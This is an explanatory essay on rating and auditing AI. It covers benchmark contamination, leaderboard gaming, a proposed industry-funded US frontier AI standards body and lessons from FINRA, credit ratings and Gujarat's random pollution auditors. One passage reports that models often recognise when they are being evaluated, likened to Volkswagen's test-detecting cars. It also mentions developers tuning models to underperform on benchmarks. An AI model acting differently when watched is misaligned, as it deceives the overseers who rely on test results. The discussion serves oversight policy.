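Companies may also respond to a rating by improving their score without improving the product. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote more than a thousand new school maths problems in the style of a popular public test. Some models scored up to about 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, probably because they had seen the old ones or close copies in training. The strongest models of the time scored about the same on both sets, so this kind of inflation varies a lot between developers.

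Companies can also raise their scores by testing many versions of a model and publishing only the best result, since some versions will score higher by luck. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of a model on Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers, before releasing Llama 4. Arena's operators replied that all developers could test models before release. That answers the complaint about favouritism, but a company that can afford to build 27 versions still has an advantage. The Future of Life Institute uses Arena's rankings to help decide which companies to grade.

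Some products perform well only while they are being tested. In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly until it was over. An AI model can sometimes recognise a test without being programmed to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), by Joe Needham and colleagues, found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance, though not as well as people.

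Even when nobody cheats, a good rating may hold only under easy conditions. Stanford HAI reports that models with good safety ratings on AILuminate, a test from the industry group MLCommons, did worse when testers used prompts designed to get round their safeguards.

Secret test questions reduce these problems, but they conflict with the openness that raters promise. AIQA publishes its criteria partly to keep scores consistent. Publishing an indicator does little harm when meeting it is useful in itself. For example, a company that trains its staff only to gain points still ends up with trained staff. Publishing does more harm when the indicator is a document, because a company can write one quickly without changing its product.

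### What buyers do with the result

In a survey of about 300 people, Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues found that a certification label increased participants' trust in AI and their stated willingness to use it, especially for important decisions (*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, 2023). The survey didn't observe any real purchases.

Trust in a label is good only if the labelled products deserve it. Benjamin Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011) found that websites with TRUSTe's well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal, and TRUSTe's requirements were too weak to keep them out. The Lamarr Institute's *AI Labels* notes that critics have also questioned whether trust seals for AI work, and recommends evaluating AI labels early.

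Evidence that ratings improve quality is less certain than people often think. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in 2003 that hygiene scores rose, customers took more notice of them and hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20 per cent. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the data and attributed the fall in illness largely to the end of an unrelated salmonella outbreak.

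Grades also become less useful as products improve. By the late 2010s, so many European fridges and washing machines were in the A+ to A+++ classes that shoppers could learn little from the label. In March 2021 the EU returned to a scale from A to G and set the new requirements so high that almost nothing qualified for an A at first. This revision took years, even though these products change slowly. A label for AI applications might need new thresholds every few months, and vendors would complain if their tools fell from A to C without having changed.

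## A standards body paid for by AI companies: the American plans of 2026

In 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI models began planning a standards body of their own. It would have far more money and technical skill than the private schemes that now award AI scores and marks, but much of that money would come from the companies whose models it judged. The American plans cover only frontier models (the most capable general models), not applications. But a body that rated applications such as hiring tools would also face the question of whether testers can be independent of the companies that pay them.

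### From an essay to an accord

In June 2026 the US government was still handling frontier models more or less case by case. An order by President Trump had created a voluntary review of up to 30 days before a model's release, but it gave officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Yet the same month the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, and Anthropic temporarily disabled both. OpenAI changed its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called these interventions excessive.

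On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led Frontier AI Standards Body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. Hassabis wanted it to start work before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

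Three days later Bloomberg reported that the administration had a similar plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it, and the new regulator would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government agency that supervises FINRA. According to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprinted the story, the White House chief of staff was reviewing the plan and Trump hadn't seen it. It was unclear what the regulator would test, who would fund it or how far the SEC would oversee AI companies.

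The companies then went ahead without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). The three had been discussing it before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing (The Information, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*).

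On 24 September The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They had originally wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support inside the administration, according to The Next Web's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan AI safety body, The Information reports* (2026).

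Five days later, six companies and Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), a company that trains and deploys frontier models should have four layers of control:

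- internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

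The administration did set up a task force to follow it up. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, lead it, according to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*. In mid-October it adopted a charter, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, adds that it told AI companies to report incidents. On 3 December it met the six companies and agreed dates, which The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) lists:

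| What each company has agreed to do | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce when it will introduce technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to have a committee of its board meet and review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

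The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. They may also start before there is much to audit, since the minimum standards are due a month after the companies hire the auditors. In the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), the companies commit to having these internal standards but not to any particular level of safety. As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company could set itself an easy limit and still pass an honest audit.

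### What the Standards Body would test

Hassabis's essay is the most detailed public account of how an industry-funded body could work. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and a threshold on each. A model that reached the thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", and its developer would become a "Frontier Lab". From there:

1. The lab shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
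2. The body tests it for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biology, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories where national security is involved. It also looks for deception and for attempts to get round safeguards.
3. The lab and the body deal with any critical weaknesses that people discover after release.
4. The body revises its tests, perhaps every quarter, and drops those that have become too easy.

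Taking part would be voluntary at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model, whether American or foreign, open or closed, would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States.

Defining a frontier model by its abilities avoids one weakness of the licensing scheme in the proposed International AI Organization, where a more efficient algorithm could let a developer train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold. But somebody has to run the benchmarks before anyone knows whether the rules apply, and a developer could avoid the review by training its model to do slightly worse on them. Hassabis hopes that labs will want frontier status for its prestige.

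The body would at first rely on advice from the labs to design its tests. Later, it would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass them. This order seems right if the body is to start quickly, but it means the labs would help write the first tests of their own models.

A review tied to release also doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally. An AI agent that does research inside a lab may be able to break into other computers even if it is never sold. Because the essay says "up to" 30 days, a lab might not have to allow the full 30.

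A pass would provide very little information about the Canadian hiring tool. The body might find that the rented language model gives no useful help to someone making a biological weapon, which is worth knowing, but it wouldn't measure how often the tool rejects qualified women. Hassabis's plan would exempt any model below the frontier, so the body wouldn't examine the model if the company switched to a smaller, cheaper one.

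The reported Standards Authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify outside auditors, which is roughly what national accreditation bodies do for ordinary certifiers. The reports didn't explain what it could do to a company that ignored it.

### How FINRA works

The comparison with FINRA is imperfect because several features that make FINRA effective depend on law. An American brokerage that deals with the public generally has to join FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms, and it can't leave and carry on trading if it dislikes the rules.

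FINRA is a private non-profit funded mainly by fees from its members, with some income from fines. Governors from outside the industry outnumber those from within it on its board. FINRA writes detailed rules, licenses individual brokers and examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. It can fine or suspend firms, or expel them from the business. In 2021, it ordered the trading app Robinhood to pay a $57 million fine and about $13 million in compensation to customers.

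The SEC has to approve most changes to FINRA's rules, inspects FINRA, and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. This supervision also protects FINRA legally. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't expel a brokerage called Alpine Securities through a fast-track procedure unless the SEC could review the decision first.

A private AI body without government oversight would have these powers only if its members granted them by contract. A company that got a bad result could resign and legally release its model the next day. Hassabis's version is much closer to FINRA, because it would have federal oversight from the start and could later keep a model off the American market.

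An AI standards body would also oversee far fewer companies than FINRA does. Apart from a few very large firms, no brokerage provides much of FINRA's income. If six AI companies paid equal shares of the new body's budget, each would supply about 17 per cent, and the body would have to think hard before upsetting one of them. FINRA can compare thousands of similar firms, while an AI body would have only a handful of unusual ones to compare.

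FINRA's record is mixed. An internal review in 2009 found that at least five sources had warned it between 2003 and 2005 about the certificates of deposit that Allen Stanford's bank was selling, which were part of a $7 billion fraud. Replacing industry funding with public control wouldn't guarantee a competent examiner, since the SEC, a public agency, had suspected Stanford since 1997 and also failed to stop him.

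### Five unresolved questions

The fullest critique of the American plans comes from people who broadly support them. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations on 23 July, think a FINRA-style body could be reasonable. Vinh Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi was chief AI adviser at NIST, the American standards institute. They list five questions that the designers have to settle:

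- Independence: industry money creates a conflict of interest. A majority of public governors helps, but those governors' own interests can shift over time.
- National security: a body that learns how to misuse every leading model would become a prime target for spies. Too much secrecy would turn it into a branch of the intelligence services, and too little involvement from those services could leave dangerous abilities unexamined.
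- Legitimacy: allies will hesitate to accept an American body that industry pays for, and the public won't trust one that ignores jobs, privacy and inequality.
- Access and talent: at present each company decides what evaluators may see, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Most of the people who can do the tests well work for the companies.
- Measurement: nobody has a settled method for assessing frontier models, and a model can change after the test.

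Nguyen and colleagues' main remedy is to divide the work among separately funded institutions. The people who write the specifications, and so define "safe" and "tested", should receive no money from AI companies. Industry money should pay for shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons. Public-interest institutions should carry out the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research institute with long experience of classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

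This arrangement keeps the companies' money out of the most important decision, how strict to make the standard. If a model has to refuse 99 per cent of requests for help with a weapon, neither OpenAI nor Google should be paying the people who chose 99 rather than 95. But Nguyen and colleagues don't name a source for the "neutral" money. A foundation might pay for the first few years, but its wealth may come from technology shares. Government funding can end with the next budget.

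Companies that built the common testing software could also influence the results through its default settings, without changing the specifications. Three government institutes had already given one model quite different reading scores, largely because they worded the instructions differently. The software would need to be open to outside inspection, and evaluators would need to be free to change its settings.

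Some of their other proposals deal with practical weaknesses. Companies should promise money and access together for several years, including access to unreleased models, so that they can't quietly withdraw either. The body should publish unclassified ratings, give the company confidential findings and keep the most dangerous details classified. It should also admit that its early results are provisional. Finally, it should certify a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one version of a model. This suits products that change every few weeks, but it has the same weakness as management certificates.

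### Supporters, critics and people with something to sell

Much of the technology industry likes Hassabis's proposal. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and the head of its AI division, Mustafa Suleyman, among those who endorsed it. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also praised it. Their agreement is notable because they are rivals, but it is weak evidence that the plan would restrain them. After a government has interrupted one of its releases, a company may well prefer a predictable review by a body it helps to fund.

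Supporters have a good argument about competence. Hassabis says the body would need substantial funding to attract first-rate people and pay for computing power, and that the money would likely come mostly from industry. An agency on civil service salaries could be unable to run the tests, let alone judge the answers. A private body might also change its tests every quarter, which would be very hard for a regulator that has to consult on each new rule.

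Amodei has argued for a stronger government role. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), he wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power, from its first day, to block a release. He signed the September accord but called it only "a start", Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

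Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, has also criticised it. In early August officials, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others reviewed a framework for evaluating models, but the officials didn't publish it. Fortune (2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Some secrecy about weapons tests is reasonable, but officials could still disclose who runs them, what counts as a pass and which companies have taken part.

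In a Reuters/Ipsos poll in September, 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't done enough to prevent serious harm. Government oversight might reassure some of them, but the government has its own ties to the industry. Greg Brockman, the OpenAI president who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

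Auditing firms also have a financial interest in audits. The accord alone should produce six contracts by the end of December, and a legal requirement would produce more. These firms may be right to recommend audits, but their opinion deserves about as much weight as a lab's opinion of self-regulation. They also have a reason to prefer rules that emphasize the regularity of audits over their quality.

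Congress could make these audits stricter. A bill known as GAAIA would have CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, license "independent verification organisations", and frontier developers would have to retain one for regular audits. Auditors would judge whether the company's precautions are adequate, and not merely whether it follows its own plan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* calls this the bill's best section, but notes that the text doesn't seem to force a company to follow the auditor's advice. The plans differ a good deal in how they treat government, money and compulsion:

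| Plan | Government's role | Money | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's Standards Body | Oversees the body | Mostly from industry | Not at first; later a condition of US deployment |
| Administration's draft of July | The body reports to the SEC | Undecided | Unclear |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | None | Presumably from the companies | Powers not announced |
| White House accord | Agrees deadlines with companies | Each company hires its own auditor | No |
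| GAAIA bill | Licenses the auditors | Each developer retains a licensed auditor | The audit is; following its advice apparently isn't |

### What happened when bond issuers paid

Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. A credit rating is an estimate of how likely a borrower is to repay. Until about 1970, rating agencies earned their money from investors who subscribed to their ratings. Then they began to charge the companies whose bonds they rated, and this issuer-pays arrangement is still usual.

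Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P's change, so that the quality of the bond couldn't explain the difference. S&P's ratings were lower on average while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P began charging them too, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, where an agency would be most tempted to be generous.

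This is good evidence that payment affects ratings, but it doesn't prove that the later ratings were worse, because S&P could have been too harsh before.

The evidence from mortgage securities is more damning. Banks combined thousands of home loans and sold claims on the payments, many of which were rated AAA, the top grade. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it rated AAA in 2006. John Griffin and Dragon Tang (2012) examined 916 packages of debt and found that a leading agency often rated a larger share of a package AAA than its own main model supported. The packages with the largest excess were later downgraded most severely.

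Conflict of interest was only one cause of the bad mortgage ratings. The agencies assumed in their models that house prices wouldn't fall across the whole country at once, and plenty of investors with their own money at stake believed the same. Issuers had also paid for ratings for over thirty years, and this had worked tolerably for ordinary company bonds. But in mortgage securities, a few large banks brought deal after deal and could take the next one to another agency. A market with six frontier developers is uncomfortably similar.

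Competition among raters doesn't solve this. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011) found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the ratings from Moody's and S&P rose and became worse at predicting defaults. If an AI company can choose among ten auditors instead of two, it has more chances to find a lenient one.

In May 2010 the US Senate voted 64 to 35 for a different arrangement, in which a public board would assign an agency to rate each new security of this kind. The final law only required the SEC to study the idea, and it was never put into use. Finance therefore provides good evidence of the problem, but this solution has not been tested there.

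### Random auditors in Gujarat

A trial of assigned auditors for polluting factories took place in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan describe it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the environmental regulator. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

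Working with the regulator, the researchers divided 473 plants at random into two groups for two years, 2009 and 2010. They left the old system in place for 240 plants and changed it for the other 233:

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chooses | Random assignment |
| Payment | The plant pays a negotiated fee | A central pool pays a fixed fee |
| Re-checking | No systematic checks | Independent engineers repeat a random sample of the readings |
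| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |

To check the auditors' reports under the old system, the researchers also sent engineers to measure pollution at the plants. The auditors had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the true figure was 59 per cent. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just below the limit.

Under the reformed system, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditing firms worked in both groups, and they reported more honestly at plants that hadn't hired them. So a few dishonest firms can't explain all the false reports under the old system.

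Plants in the reformed group also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the others. A standard deviation measures the usual spread between plants, so this was a modest but real improvement. The reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the regulator could impose heavy penalties on serious polluters, including closure. Honest audits might have much less effect on companies that face no penalty. Gujarat's regulator later adopted random assignment in its own rules.

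The reform combined several changes, so the experiment can't fully separate their effects. For example, random assignment without re-checking might have produced independent auditors who were lazy instead of lenient.

### An auditor for each AI company

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, much as in Gujarat's old system. Suppose an auditing firm earns $5 million a year from an AI company and thinks a harsh report would carry a 40 per cent chance of losing the contract. A harsh report then has an expected cost of $2 million a year. If a central office assigns the auditors, a harsh report costs the firm nothing. If engineers also repeat a fifth of the audits, and a firm caught filing a false report loses $20 million of future work, a false report has an expected cost of $4 million.

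The money in the central pool could still come from AI companies. The honesty of an audit seems to depend on whether the company can choose the auditor, reduce its fee or dismiss it. A compulsory levy on frontier developers, with a public office to assign the work, would remove most of that control. The United States already does part of this in accounting. After the collapse of Enron, whose auditor had earned more from consulting for it than from auditing it, Congress set up a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of listed companies, and a compulsory levy pays for most of its budget. But each company's independent directors still choose its auditor.

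The Gujarat experiment is not evidence that industry can also safely fund the people who write the criteria, because the government set the pollution limits and the auditors only measured against them. The stricter rule that Nguyen and colleagues propose for specifications therefore seems justified, even if industry pays for the checking.

Copying the reform for frontier AI would be difficult in other ways. Random assignment needs a pool of competent auditors, and only a few may be able to examine a frontier model. Many of their staff have worked for one of the companies or hope to. A firm that audited Anthropic this year and OpenAI the next would learn secrets from both, so companies would demand strict confidentiality, perhaps with a waiting period between assignments.

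AI tests are also harder to re-check. An engineer in Gujarat could take a second reading from the same chimney and expect a similar result. If a second team finds that a model helps with 4 per cent of dangerous requests and the first found 1 per cent, the first team may have been lenient, or the two may have used different prompts. To find out which, the second team would have to start with the first team's prompts, code and records before trying attacks of its own.

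Applications are probably an easier place to start than models. More firms can count a hiring tool's errors than can test a model's knowledge of virology, and testing the tool on 2,000 old job applications reveals no secrets about how the developer trained the underlying model. The main obstacle for a small vendor would be the cost, and a levy proportional to sales would remove much of that obstacle.

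The accord could gain some legal force in the meantime. The FTC can act against companies that deceive consumers, and it has long treated broken public promises about privacy as deception. It could treat an AI company the same way for advertising that an independent auditor had checked its models when none had. In 2014 the FTC took action against TRUSTe, the privacy-seal company, for skipping more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it had promised. Such enforcement would punish companies for false statements but not for weak standards.

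### Could an American body become an international one?

Hassabis calls his proposed body a starting point for shared international standards and hopes it will lead other countries towards a consensus on the most serious risks. He doesn't explain how other governments would join or vote. The leaders whose plans Axios compares all want a body with international reach, but they want the United States to set its terms, so it would not really be an international body.

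FINRA offers little help in designing an international body, because its authority stops at the US border. A broker can't sell to the public in London on an American licence alone. Securities regulators in different countries cooperate, mostly by sharing information about suspected fraud, but each sets its own rules and makes its own decisions.

American tests could still influence AI abroad without any agreement. If the leading American companies release a model only after it has passed, customers in South Korea and Brazil get the same tested model. Their governments may be content to benefit from the testing and do nothing themselves. Once the tests became compulsory, foreign developers that wanted American customers would also have to take them.

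Nguyen and colleagues expect the EU, the UK, South Korea and Japan to be reluctant to accept the body formally, and they want it to reserve seats for allied governments from the start. The EU has its own law on powerful general models and officials to enforce it, so it is unlikely to hand the decision to a body on which American companies sit. Other governments are also looking beyond the United States. In late September the EU and 21 countries jointly called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to The Next Web.

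Allies might accept the American test results but make their own judgments about the models. A British or Japanese official could read the results, repeat a few of the tests and then apply a different threshold. The body would have to share its methods and detailed results, and its classified work would make that harder. Allies would also want tests of their own. Japan's institute found one model far easier to trick in Japanese than in English, and an American body with a 30-day limit might not test in Japanese at all.

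A board seat for an allied government would be more useful if it came with access to the test results and a vote on the specifications. A representative who could only comment on decisions would have trouble defending them at home. But the companies would resist sharing secrets with more governments, and American officials would probably object to foreign votes on tests that involve national security.

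China would almost certainly refuse to take part on these terms. A Chinese developer would have to give an unreleased model to an American body that works with US government laboratories. Beijing would be no more likely to allow this than Washington would be to let Anthropic send its next model to Shanghai. China also has its own forum, WAICO.

Developers such as Moonshot publish versions of their models that anyone can download, so the body could still test many Chinese models, but only after their release. A law could stop American cloud companies from offering a model that failed, but people would already have copies, and the verdict wouldn't bind anyone in Nairobi or Jakarta. Meanwhile, American companies would be waiting for their own results. Sacks made this complaint in July when Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared, saying that America was "tying itself in knots".

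An American body could more plausibly be one national part of a wider system, such as the proposed International AI Organization, which would assess how well each country inspects its own companies. To pass that assessment, the body would need legal powers and some independence from the companies it regulates. Hassabis's Standards Body might eventually qualify if its tests became compulsory and the government kept real control. A private authority that companies could leave at will would be very unlikely to qualify.
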